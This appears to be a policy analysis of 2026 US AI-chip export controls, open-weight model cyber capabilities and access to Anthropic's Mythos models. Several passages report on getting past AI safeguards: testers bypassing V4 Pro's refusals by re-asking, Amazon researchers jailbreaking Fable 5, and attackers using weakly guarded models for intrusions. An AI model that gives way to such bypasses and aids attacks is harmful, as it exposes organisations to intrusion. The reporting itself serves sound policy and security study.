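Industry sources told Teoh that about half of this capacity serves the Chinese market. In *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls*, the economist Garcia Herrero (2026) estimates that 32% of live capacity in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia is linked to China, and over 45% in Malaysia and Thailand. The regional figure would be 63% if every unidentified tenant were Chinese. The range is wide because people outside the industry don't know who uses much of this capacity.

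Garcia Herrero also cites an estimate from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that chips rented abroad make up 23% of China's computing power in 2026. About two-thirds of that rented compute is in South-East Asia, so the region hosts about 15% of China's total. If China can use 2.8 million H100-equivalents, as ChinaTalk estimated, roughly 430,000 of them are in South-East Asia. They would draw about 600 megawatts, which is at least compatible with the industry's claim that Chinese customers use half of Malaysia's 1,400 megawatts.

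### What happened after the rule

Nvidia told the companies that build its chips into servers to stop shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, the Financial Times reported on 26 November. Dell and Supermicro then told buyers there that Nvidia would not let them deliver, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia halts server shipments to four South-east Asian countries, including Singapore* (2026). Yicai Global's *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply* calls the suspension temporary, but the Financial Times' three sources did not make clear whether it was. The reported halt did not cover Brazil, which faces the same licence requirement, so Nvidia seems to have made its own judgement about where the risk is.

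Bank lending slowed as well. *US Chip Curbs Freeze Billions in Asian Data Centre Loans* (Faisal, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report of 25 November about four troubled loans worth $7.8 billion in total. The News International's *US chip curbs trigger bank scrutiny of Asia AI data centres* (2026) describes three loans without naming its source, and The Business Times' *Banks pause US$480 million chip loan tied to China’s ByteDance* (2026) describes another. These four loans total $7.75 billion, so they are almost certainly the four in the Bloomberg report. Reuters later reported a fifth troubled loan.

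| Borrower | Size of loan | What lenders did | Chinese customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge Data Centres | $6.6 billion | Delayed sharing the loan among more banks | ByteDance |
| Borrower of a loan for chips | $480 million | Paused it | ByteDance |
| Digital Halo | $372 million | At least one bank declined to underwrite it | Alibaba |
| GMI Cloud | $300 million | A private credit fund stepped back | Tencent (expected) |
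| Zankore | Up to $3.1 billion | Stalled; Zankore has drawn nothing | None reported |

Bridge accounts for 85% of Bloomberg's total. *US banks add chip-curbs clause to Bain data centre loan* (Dina, 2026) reports that Citi and JPMorgan have added export control terms to Bridge's loan. The added terms suggest that the banks still expect to lend. Bloomberg had found no cancelled deals by 25 November.

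The Zankore loan is smaller but more informative about the effect on third countries, because Zankore's problem is mainly that it is in Indonesia, while the other four borrowers have a problem with Chinese customers. Nokia, Nvidia and an Indonesian telecoms company are developing Zankore, an Indonesian neocloud. Its lenders, including Citigroup and ING, are now asking whether it can legally bring the chips to Indonesia and what happens if Washington delays, denies or withdraws a licence, according to The Business Times' *New US chip curbs prompt tighter bank scrutiny* (2026).

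By 13 November, three days before BIS announced the rule, bankers had told Teoh that about half of all financing for new Malaysian data centres had stopped and that they expected delays of up to six months. They were reacting to the Megaspeed scandal and to rumours of new controls, so these two widely repeated claims are weaker evidence of the rule's effect than they look. In the same week YTL Power, a Malaysian company whose data centre business is an Nvidia partner, lost an eighth of its market value as investors tried to work out how much business it did with Megaspeed.

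The other claim, that up to half of signed future capacity in South-East Asia "may not happen", comes from one unnamed source in Shanghai who used to manage a Malaysian project. He told Mustaffa that operators reserve far more electricity than they currently need, because locking in the price can be worth more than the penalty for not using it. If so, companies would not have built some of that capacity anyway.

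The limit on serving Chinese customers poses a greater risk to Thailand than direct chip sales do, according to Thailand Business News' *US AI Chip Curbs Put Thailand’s 750-Billion-Baht Data Centre Pipeline* (2026).

Governments in the region have mostly responded by policing the trade harder. In July 2025 Malaysia began requiring permits for American AI chips leaving the country. On 10 November its trade minister said that Megaspeed's local arm was not under investigation, because there was no credible evidence against it. Three days later his ministry said that it had not cleared the company, and within another week Malaysia was investigating it. Ang reports that Indonesian officials had raided Megaspeed's Indonesian subsidiary earlier in the year, as part of an inquiry that the FBI requested, and found server racks with the GPUs missing. Neither country has yet gained an exemption by cooperating,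 and the missing GPUs are a fairly good argument for a licence requirement.

### The exclusion for American buyers

American-owned buyers can still bring chips into the five listed countries without a licence. Garekar calls the result a "two-tier operating environment" in Singapore, with Amazon, Microsoft and Google in the upper tier. Digital Realty, an American company that rents out data centre space, seemed in no hurry the day after the announcement. Its regional head told a roundtable that "it's still an interim rule". The rule is more urgent for a Malaysian neocloud with servers stuck at Dell.

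If regional capacity shifted to American firms, they would gain ownership of the chips, along with the customers and most of the profit from renting the chips out, but the data centres could stay with their current landlords. According to Garcia Herrero, 16% of South-East Asia's data centres are built by the companies that use them. The other 84% are colocation sites, where a landlord provides the building, power and cooling and the tenant brings the servers. A Malaysian landlord could therefore lose ByteDance as a tenant, sign up Microsoft and stay in business.

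The rule also pushes existing chips toward American cloud companies. Operators with Chinese tenants are reportedly trying to sell their Nvidia chips, according to Nanos and colleagues. Morrison Foerster notes that the licence requirement applies to transfers within the five countries as well as shipments to them. A Malaysian university would therefore need a licence to buy these second-hand chips, while a nearby American cloud company would not.

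But American companies probably won't replace all the lost Chinese demand. Chinese developers came to Johor because they couldn't buy the chips at home, while American developers can just as easily use data centers in Texas. Suppose American cloud companies have 40 of every 100 units of the region's compute, Chinese users have 32 and local firms have 28. If the Chinese users leave and American companies take up half of their share, the total falls to 84 units and the American share rises to two-thirds. Local firms keep their 28 units but can't add more without the US government's permission.

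American private equity funds own four of the region's ten largest operators, and Bain Capital in Boston owns Bridge. Some of these operators might qualify for the exclusion through their parent, depending on how BIS treats companies owned by funds. Qualifying wouldn't save Bridge's business with ByteDance, because the remote-access control also applies to American-owned data centres.

The first effect on a local start-up could well be cheaper compute. If Chinese tenants leave by 17 February 2027, their landlords will have idle chips that they can rent to a Malaysian company without a licence. A start-up in Kuala Lumpur that needs 64 chips for a month, or about 46,000 chip-hours, would pay $92,000 at $2 per chip-hour. If the local neoclouds later stop growing and the start-up has to pay an American cloud company $4 per chip-hour, the same use would cost $184,000.

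An AI start-up could rent computing power from a data centre in Japan or India, because training a model doesn't require the chips to be nearby. It therefore has less to lose from the controls than a neocloud, a company that rents out AI chips. Hospitals and government agencies that must keep their data in the country have fewer choices, and so do universities that want their own machines.

The rule may hurt local chip designers more directly. Garcia Herrero reads its section on foundries as requiring manufacturers such as TSMC to get a licence for chips designed in the four South-East Asian countries, as well as in China. More precisely, the rule makes it harder for a foundry to show that such a chip falls outside the controls. In March 2025 Malaysia agreed to pay Arm, a British chip design company, $250 million over ten years for designs and training, so that Malaysian firms could develop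 their own chips. American controls could now apply to an advanced AI chip from that programme before it is manufactured.

### Hosting data centres and developing AI

In *AI Compute Sovereignty* (2025), Zoe Hawkins, Vili Lehdonvirta and Boxi Wu examine national control over AI computing by asking where a data centre is, which country's company runs it and which country's company designed the chips. They found that the major public clouds have AI chips in only about 30 countries, and that most of those countries depend on foreign companies to run the data centres and design the chips.

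A fourth question is who uses the machines. Suppose a Singaporean company installs American chips in Johor and rents them to ByteDance. Malaysia gets construction work, taxes, electricity sales and a modest number of permanent jobs. ByteDance gets a trained model, and its engineers learn how to train the next one. If the lease ends, Malaysia loses substantial income, but no Malaysian model is delayed. The roughly 430,000 chips that Chinese companies use in South-East Asia therefore count much more towards Chinese AI development than towards Malaysian AI development.

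Hosting data centres can also help a country develop its own AI. YTL used its position as an Nvidia partner to build ILMU, a Malay language model that it launched in August 2025. A fall in YTL's share price or a delay to its servers could therefore slow work on ILMU as well as YTL's hosting business. Data centres also train technicians, although their skills don't always carry over to other jobs. A project manager who left a China-linked computing firm in Johor in October, for personal reasons, told Mustaffa that he might now have to change industries.

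India shows how far a small amount of compute can go when local developers control it. In April 2025 the government's IndiaAI Mission chose Sarvam AI, a start-up in Bengaluru, to build an Indian language model and gave it the use of 4,096 H100s for six months. If the chips ran at 40% of their theoretical peak, they could perform

$$4{,}096 \times 989 \times 10^{12} \times 1.58 \times 10^{7}\ \text{s} \times 0.4 \approx 2.6 \times 10^{25}$$

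operations. That is about a quarter of the 10<sup>26</sup> at which the Diffusion Rule would have started to control a model. Sarvam had about one chip for every hundred that Chinese companies use in South-East Asia, and it was enough to train a serious model, though not one at the frontier.

### The Gulf, Brazil, India, Europe and Africa

| Region | An indication of its compute | American licence for advanced chips, since 19 November 2026 | Project |
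|---|---|---|---|
| Four listed South-East Asian countries | Roughly 430,000 H100-equivalents in Chinese use | Yes, except for American-owned buyers | Zankore, Indonesia |
| The Gulf | Up to 35,000 GB300s each approved for two companies in November 2025 | Yes, including for American-owned buyers | Five-gigawatt campus, Abu Dhabi |
| Brazil | Few large AI clusters | Yes, except for American-owned buyers | TikTok data centre, Ceará |
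| India | About 38,000 chips in a public pool in late 2025 | No general requirement | Sarvam AI's language model |
| Europe | About 24,000 GPUs in its largest public AI machine | No general requirement in most countries | JUPITER, Germany |
| Africa | 3,000 GPUs planned for a first site | Not in most countries; Egypt is an exception | Cassava, South Africa |

**The Gulf** can buy many advanced chips, but on strict terms. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised sales of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips each to G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia, on condition that they met security and reporting requirements. At about 2.5 H100s per chip, each allocation equals about 88,000 H100s, slightly more than Huawei's data centre at Horinger. The November 2026 rule restored the older licence requirement for the Gulf, and the exclusion for American buyers applies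 only to the five newly listed countries. Microsoft therefore needs a licence to send these chips to Abu Dhabi but not to Johor.

The Gulf states got advanced AI chips by negotiating with Washington and siding with the United States over China. G42, an Emirati AI company, agreed to remove Huawei equipment before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024. The Emirates also agreed to host a large amount of computing capacity for American companies. Under a preliminary agreement that Reuters reported in May 2025, the country could import 500,000 advanced chips a year, with a fifth going to G42 and the rest to American companies. G42's share would still give it far more compute than almost any company in South-East Asia.

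**Brazil** faces the same legal terms as Malaysia but has a much smaller industry to disrupt. In December 2025 TikTok, whose parent company ByteDance is Chinese, announced that it would invest more than 200 billion reais (about $37 billion) in a data centre in the state of Ceará. The exception for recommendation software could cover much of what TikTok does, but any advanced AI chips would still need a licence to enter Brazil. The Brazilian government says it is monitoring developments closely (Gibson, 2026, *US chip crackdown drags Southeast Asia, Brazil into AI fight*).

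**India** now faces neither a national quota nor a general licence requirement. It could attract projects that would otherwise have gone to Malaysia, such as a data centre for Australian or Japanese customers. It won't gain much from Chinese tenants who relocate, because the remote-access control would still apply to them there. India also has the advantage of not needing to settle its position with Washington. Nigel Green of the financial adviser deVere Group told Gibson that the countries that settle theirs quickly will attract most of the next round of projects.

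**Europe** can buy the chips. However, Garcia Herrero says the remote-access control may cover ByteDance's data centres in Finland, and that deals in Japan are already under review. JUPITER, a public supercomputer that opened in Germany in September 2025, has about 24,000 Nvidia processors for researchers and companies. Being able to buy the chips hasn't put Europe at the frontier, as Mistral's record shows, so money and demand matter at least as much as export licences.

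Most countries in **Africa** can import AI chips without an American licence, but they have very few because capital is expensive, electricity is unreliable and too few customers can pay in dollars. In March 2025 Cassava Technologies, which runs data centres across the continent, announced plans for 3,000 Nvidia GPUs in South Africa and about 9,000 more in other countries over several years.

Across these regions, stricter rules don't reliably mean less compute. The Gulf needs a licence for every advanced chip but has far more of these chips than Africa. Licences do the most damage where a region has the money, electricity and customers and lacks only the chips. In late 2026, South-East Asia fits that description best.

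### What countries use instead

Critics of the controls expect countries that can't get Nvidia's chips to buy Huawei's. In the near term that would be difficult and expensive. Garcia Herrero puts the performance of Huawei's Ascend 950DT and a rival chip from Cambricon 55 to 75% below that of the H100, so a buyer would need two to four of them to match one H100. At September's price of about $37,000 for an Ascend 950DT card, matching an H100, which Nvidia introduced in 2022, would cost at least $80,000. Huawei also isn't selling its chips abroad for now, only renting them out.

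The legal risk also deters buyers. BIS warned in May 2025 that using Ascend chips could violate American export controls, because Huawei had probably designed or made them with American technology. A Malaysian company that bought Huawei's chips because it couldn't get a licence for Nvidia's might harm its chances of ever getting one.

Chinese open-weight models are a far more popular substitute. They cost nothing to download, run on Nvidia's chips and need no American licence. In September 2025 G42 and a university in Abu Dhabi released K2 Think, a reasoning model built on Alibaba's Qwen. Two months later AI Singapore, a national research programme, released a version of its South-East Asian language model also built on Qwen. It had built earlier versions on models from Meta and Google.

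Both developers chose Qwen because it was good and handled several Asian languages well, not because of export controls. Singapore could still import Nvidia's chips freely at the time, and neither developer had lost access to American open models. But these examples show that a country can combine American and Chinese technology, as G42 did when it satisfied Washington about its hardware and then used a Chinese model.

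A downloaded model is also harder for foreign governments to cut off than a chip supply or an online service. If Beijing or Washington changed its rules, AI Singapore would still have its copy of Qwen. It would lose access only to future versions, and it would need people who can improve the model without Alibaba's help.

National computing programmes give local developers more control by reducing their dependence on American cloud companies, but the programmes still depend on American hardware. India's public pool and Germany's JUPITER both rely heavily on Nvidia chips. Brazil's government set aside 23 billion reais over four years in its 2024 national AI plan and promised one of the world's most powerful supercomputers. If it builds the supercomputer with Nvidia chips, it will need a US export licence.

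## Whether the controls limit hostile cyber capability

BIS partly justifies the chip rules by the danger of AI-assisted hacking, but the rules mainly affect training, and an attacker doesn't have to train a model to use one. A criminal can download and run a published model such as Qwen, and can keep the copy whatever the US or Chinese government decides, just as AI Singapore can. Attackers can also use a closed model through the developer's service, under a false name if necessary.

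### Training a model, running it and borrowing one

Criminals don't train frontier models, because only a few companies, and the governments that can call on them, have enough chips. If chip limits delay Chinese developers, they also delay the Chinese government's access to a domestic model with strong hacking ability.

Running a finished model takes far less compute. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study by the British testing institute, estimates that one long attempt to break into a simulated company network costs about $46 with GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model. If an H100 rents for $2 an hour, $46 buys 23 chip-hours. A Chinese company renting 760 H100s, just under the threshold of the November rule, could then make nearly 800 attempts a day:

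$$\frac{760 \times 24}{23} \approx 790$$

Ten thousand attempts a day would take about 9,600 H100s, or about 0.3% of the 2.8 million that ChinaTalk estimates China can use. This figure is rough because the price used to calculate it may include a profit or a subsidy. But even if it is wrong by a factor of ten, chip limits can't stop a government from running a model it already has.

A national shortage of chips matters more in the search for unknown flaws, because there is always more software to check. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. If both countries used the same share of their compute to look for flaws, had equally good models, and found flaws in proportion to their compute, the United States would find a given flaw first about 88% of the time (72 ÷ 82).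 China would find it first the other 12% of the time, and could raise that figure by moving chips from other work.

An attacker who uses a closed model needs no AI chips. In late 2025, according to Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), Anthropic reported the first large espionage campaign carried out almost entirely by AI. Anthropic attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group using Anthropic's own model, Claude. Chip export limits could not have prevented this, but better customer checks might have.

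| Control | Training a model | Running a downloaded model | Using a closed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on chips and chipmaking machines | Can delay Chinese developers | Limit a country's total, but hardly any single operation | No effect |
| The remote-access rule | Can take away large rented clusters | No effect on a customer with fewer than about 760 H100s | No effect |
| Customer checks and withdrawal orders for closed models | Make distillation harder | No effect | Can cut attackers off, unless they find a reseller |
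| Limits on publishing weights (the US has none) | No direct effect | Work only before publication | No effect |

### The Kimi K3 evaluation

In July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI (2026) jointly tested the hacking ability of Kimi K3. They published the results on 23 July, four days before Moonshot's deadline for releasing the weights.

ExploitBench measures how far a model gets towards building a working attack from each of 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' code. K3 scored 32%, ahead of the previous open-weight leader, GLM-5.2, at 24%. But K3 never reached the most serious outcome, in which the attacker can run any code on the target. The leading US models reached it in 20 of the 41 cases on average.

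The other test, The Last Ones, simulates an attack on a company network of about 20 machines. It has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. K3 got to step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 to step 11 and the leading US models to step 28.5. K3 finished the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two most capable US models had finished it in six and seven of ten attempts.

Even a one-in-ten success rate is dangerous, because an attacker can try many targets. If a hundred companies had networks like the simulated one, K3 might get through ten of them. Real networks are usually harder to attack than the simulation, which had no active defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms and a deliberately planted attack route. The evaluators concluded only that K3 could attack small, weakly defended systems by itself, once somebody directed it to and gave it access to the network.

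They called the results preliminary, with good reason. K3's hosting arrangements allowed only a selection of tests, so its overall cyber score rests on ExploitBench alone, while the other models' scores draw on many more tasks. Ten attempts is also a small sample. A model with a true success rate of 30% would succeed at most once in ten attempts about 15% of the time, so K3 could be considerably better than its single success suggests.

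The evaluators also switched off the US models' safeguards to measure the most those models could do. The public versions have safeguards, while K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks. The gap between what a criminal can get from K3 and from a public American model is therefore smaller than the gap in scores, and K3 may be more useful for some tasks.

Irregular's separate evaluation, *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, found that K3 had begun to solve long attack scenarios on which every publicly evaluated model scored zero at the end of 2025. K3 still seemed to have more trouble with continuing a long operation after setbacks than with basic knowledge.

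### How far open-weight models lag

In its July study, AISI compared open-weight models with earlier closed ones on two kinds of test.

The first kind was a set of 70 separate tasks, ranging from ones suited to a data analyst who knows little about security to ones suited to a specialist with ten years' experience. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well at every level of difficulty as the best closed models from four months earlier. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Anthropic's Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

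The lag was longer on the simulated networks. On The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. AISI gives this result less weight because it has few simulated networks but many separate tasks.

AISI puts the lag at four to seven months, compared with the six to ten months it measured in earlier internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The new range fits GLM-5.2 better than V4 Pro. On The Last Ones, V4 Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, a closed model released seven months earlier that wasn't the best even then, so V4 Pro's lag on that test was more than seven months. However, AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open-weight models. A determined attacker would, so the lag may be shorter in practice.

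Later measurements are similar. In October 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight model was six to seven months behind in cyber capability (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* identifies that model as Z.ai's GLM-5.3. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that Moonshot's newest model, whose weights came out in November, matched a closed model from June on three new simulated networks with stronger security. AISI thinks the gap has "broadly held".

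But models on both sides of the gap have become much more capable. Neither K3.1 Pro nor Mythos 5 could complete AISI's hardest network, presumably the one called Zero Energy, which has stronger defences and no planted route. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models did so in every completed run, again with safeguards off. If the lag stays at about six months, by mid-2027 anyone will be able to download a model that can solve Zero Energy.

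All of these open-weight models are Chinese, so the lag also roughly measures how far China's public models trail in hacking. It doesn't measure how much chip limits contribute to that gap, and it would miss any stronger model that a Chinese company had given only to the Chinese government.

### What a few months are worth

A company that runs a closed model can watch for abuse, improve its safeguards, ban users or withdraw the model. It loses these options when it publishes the weights, because people can copy the files to private machines that nobody monitors. They can also often undo the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. AISI's testers had little need to do that with V4 Pro, because they could get past its refusals by asking again a few times. If K3 turns out to be more dangerous than the July tests suggested, Moonshot can't withdraw the published weights.

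That makes the months before publication valuable to defenders. AISI has also measured how long a hacking task, in terms of a human expert's time, models can complete with 80% reliability. In February 2026 it estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. On that trend, a model that is *L* months ahead can handle tasks longer by a factor of

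$$2^{L/4.7}$$

A four-month lead gives a 1.8-fold advantage, and a seven-month lead gives a 2.8-fold advantage. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 have since exceeded the trend, so the advantage may be larger now.

How much defenders gain from that lead depends on how fast they install fixes. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has told organisations to prepare for a "patch wave", a rush of updates across all their systems, The Record reports. Hurrying also carries risks, as widespread patching of flaws found by AI seems to have contributed to recent outages, according to Johnson (2026) in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*.

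A security fix can also help attackers, because the changed code points to the flaw. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) describes a controlled test in which GLM-5.3 turned published Firefox fixes into working exploits before the fixes reached users. It did this for six releases of the browser, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. For flaws like these, a lag in model capability doesn't protect defenders, because an open-weight model is already good enough to exploit them. Protection depends instead on how quickly the update reaches users after the developer publishes the fix.

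Johnson reports that Rob Joyce, a former American official, compares the coming years to a forest fire that does great damage but also clears away the brush. If he is right, a delay is most valuable now, before people have fixed the worst of the software flaws that have built up over decades.

### What attackers used in autumn 2026

AI-assisted attacks came later than many people expected. In June 2026 the intelligence agencies of the United States, Britain and three allies warned that AI could transform hacking within months. According to *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026), software makers had issued fixes at record rates by late September, but nobody had seen a comparable rise in attacks.

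On 24 November, in a post called *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), the NCSC said it had observed "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Attackers were using software designed for testing an organisation's own security, which lets an AI model plan and carry out an attack. They combined it with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", who sell unauthorised access to a model that runs on somebody else's servers.

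The AI-driven attacks exploited no new weaknesses. The NCSC thinks ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly all of them, as Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*. The AI tools were cheap to run, and faster and more thorough than a human attacker without them, but they were also noisy and therefore easy to detect.

The security company CrowdStrike tracks dozens of groups that leave more and more of their decisions to AI. Its analyst Eric Loui told a conference that many get by with older models, such as DeepSeek's, whose safeguards are easy to overcome. In one case an attacker gave an AI agent only the most basic instructions and a target, a healthcare organisation in Argentina. The agent found and exploited a weakness within 90 minutes.

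Attackers don't need a frontier model to do a lot of harm. In an earlier forecast, the NCSC said that by 2027 AI would almost certainly help attackers exploit known flaws in systems whose owners hadn't updated them. A hospital that hasn't installed a two-year-old security fix is in danger from attackers using a mediocre model as well as from those using the best one.

The NCSC didn't publish a count, so nobody outside can tell how large the rise was. It is also more likely to notice clumsy attacks than quiet ones, and a state agency with a better model and more patience might be inside a ministry's network undetected. The autumn attacks are therefore good evidence about ordinary crime but not about the best state hackers.

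### Which attackers the controls can delay

Frontier models have a clear advantage in turning flaws in well-built software into full exploits and in getting through a defended network without help. Intelligence agencies want both capabilities. If chip limits keep Chinese developers several months behind, the limits could delay these capabilities.

Slowing China's AI development does not necessarily slow its hacking to the same degree, because China had skilled human hackers long before it had good language models, and they can supply much of what a weaker model lacks. States also use easy methods, and the FBI has warned that state-sponsored groups use the same AI attack software as criminals. The head of the NCSC attributes 75% of cyberattacks on British infrastructure to hostile states, according to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*. Yet the NCSC's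 forecast for 2028 is mostly about attackers exploiting known flaws in old equipment on a large scale, which an open-weight model can already help with.

Booz Allen says that by mid-August suspected Chinese state hackers had reportedly used autonomous AI against several government organisations in an Asian country. It doesn't follow that the controls had failed, since the attackers might have done more with a better model. (Booz Allen also sells cyber services, so it gains from alarming its readers.)

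Against ordinary crime, chip controls do almost nothing directly. Criminals can rent the few chips they need, or buy stolen access and need none.

Chip controls can also limit cybercrime indirectly. Because the best open-weight models are Chinese, anything that slows Chinese developers also delays when criminals in any country can download a given capability. If chip limits have put Chinese models three months further behind than they would otherwise be, defenders everywhere get three extra months before each new level of hacking ability becomes free to download. This is probably the best argument that chip controls help against crime, and supporters seldom make it.

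It has limits. American and European companies publish weights too, so if Chinese developers fell far enough behind, the date would depend on a Western release instead. Also, the extra months help only against criminals who use the newest open-weight models, and Loui's account suggests that many don't.

Some supporters of open-weight models have begun to worry about cyber risks, including Nathan Lambert, who writes about the models. After a wave of serious software flaws became public in October 2026, he asked whether he had underestimated the danger (Lambert, 2026, *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*). He noted that emergency responders were under strain, but thought this "seems like the system working".

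### What data would test this

The most useful missing information is which model an attacker used. Investigators sometimes learn this from logs or from the model's developer. If agencies such as the NCSC recorded the model and its release date for each incident, researchers could calculate how far attackers' models usually lag behind the frontier. Each month of delay matters if attackers switch to new open-weight models within weeks of release, but a few extra months will make little difference in the near term if the typical model is a year old.

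Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights have been public since November 2026, can break into better-defended networks than earlier open-weight models could. If a lack of capability has been holding criminals back, break-ins during 2027 should rise faster at well-defended organisations than at poorly defended ones. If they rise at the same pace at both, cheap tools are the more likely cause of the increase.

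Existing statistics are too coarse to show whether export controls limit hostile cyber capability. The telecoms company Verizon found that 31% of data breaches began with an exploited software flaw, up from 20% a year earlier, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model*. But that share would also rise if fewer breaches began with stolen passwords, and it doesn't separate attacks that used AI from those that didn't. Counting known and previously unknown flaws separately would help more, because a strong model makes the greatest difference with unknown ones.

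The effect on state hackers will be the hardest to measure because governments keep most of the evidence secret. They could publish, after a delay, yearly counts of the previously unknown security flaws they find Chinese state groups using. A fall after February 2027, when Chinese developers may lose much of their rented compute, would be consistent with the security argument for the controls, but it could also mean the groups had become better at hiding.

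## Whether withholding models weakens other countries' cyber defence

The developer of a closed model, or the government that regulates the developer, can cut off a hospital's security team as easily as a hacker. Both restricted access to Anthropic's Mythos models in 2026. Anthropic decided who could use them from April, except for 18 days in June when the US government decided. European complaints often don't distinguish between the two restrictions, although the government's order was in force for only a small part of the time that the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, spent waiting for access.

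### Who got Mythos, and when

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not release it to the public. Nolan (2026) reported that the company feared the model could make large AI-driven cyberattacks more likely that year. Anthropic instead offered the model to members of Project Glasswing so that they could repair important software before attackers had anything similar. According to Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing*, the launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic set aside up to $100 million in free use, so price did not keep others out.

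The launch partners were all American. People in other countries also benefit when the partners fix flaws, but a foreign agency could not use the model on its own country's systems or see which flaws the partners were finding.

Britain was the early exception. UK AISI published its test results within a week, and some British financial institutions had access by the end of May. When Politico asked eight national cybersecurity agencies in Europe, only Germany's BSI said it was talking to Anthropic, and it could not test the model. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus* attributes this mainly to a lack of capacity. UK AISI has £100 million in public funding and more than 100 technical staff, while the EU's AI Office had struggled to fill key posts. That helps explain why Anthropic went to the UK before the EU, but not why the BSI, a large and experienced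 technical agency, got talks but no access.

OpenAI took advantage of the gap. In May George Osborne, an OpenAI executive and former British finance minister, wrote to the European Commission offering access to a new model that could find software flaws, according to LaCasse's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*.

Anthropic was under pressure by then. The European Central Bank had called in euro-area banks to discuss Mythos, and finance ministers wanted access, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is finally giving the EU access to Mythos*. After a meeting in San Francisco on 29 May, Anthropic offered the model to ENISA, but the agency could not use it until the EU had set up secure arrangements, according to Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model*. The two sides also had to agree on how much of the EU's systems the American company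 could see, according to heise online's *Anthropic opens Mythos*.

On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). Anthropic did not publish the full list, but CPO Magazine's *Lead EU Cybersecurity Agency to Receive Early Access to Mythos AI* names NATO, South Korea's internet security agency KISA, Samsung and SK Telecom. None of the members it names is from Africa, Latin America or South-East Asia, though some unnamed ones may be. Even if the new group covered 20 countries, more than 170 had no organisation in it.

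### The order of 12 June

Anthropic released two new models on 9 June. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards. Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, went only to a small number of Glasswing partners. Two days later Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called administration officials about a report in which its researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. At least five other companies also called, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

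An Anthropic source told Axios that the government phoned at 1 p.m. on Friday 12 June and gave the company 90 minutes to take the models down. An is-informed letter, which imposes a licence requirement on one company, arrived from the Commerce Department at 5:21 p.m. It barred every foreign national, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign staff, from using either model. The order took effect at once and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut off access for everyone, including Americans. Fable 5's users had lost access by about 10 p.m.

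Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* reports that the export controls affected even the National Security Agency, the American signals intelligence service, because it had been using the latest Mythos. Some of the roughly 200 organisations with the older Mythos Preview kept it. *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) names only two of them, Dragos and Cisco, both American.

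Two weeks later, on 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick exempted "certain trusted partners" from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. The exemption also covered foreign employees of those partners and of Anthropic. About 100 organisations regained access to the model. All of them were American, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

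Lutnick lifted the rest of the order on 30 June. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity, and cooperate with the government on protocols for these and future models. He wrote in his letter that the department could reimpose the restrictions if Anthropic failed to keep its commitments or circumstances changed, according to Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*.

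Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, but Mythos 5 did not, because Anthropic was still working out with the government which foreign partners could have it.

### The dispute over the reasons

The government argued that the model could help hackers, that its safeguards had failed, and that Anthropic would not act. David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, wrote that officials had asked Anthropic's Dario Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, that Amodei refused, and that they then reluctantly issued the order. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had shown a "lack of seriousness".

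The hurry would make much more sense if a China-linked group had already used the jailbreak. The Executive Brief's *White House export controls shut Anthropic’s Fable 5* relays a report by the news site Semafor that officials suspected this. Semafor's sources were unnamed, and it was unclear what supported the suspicion.

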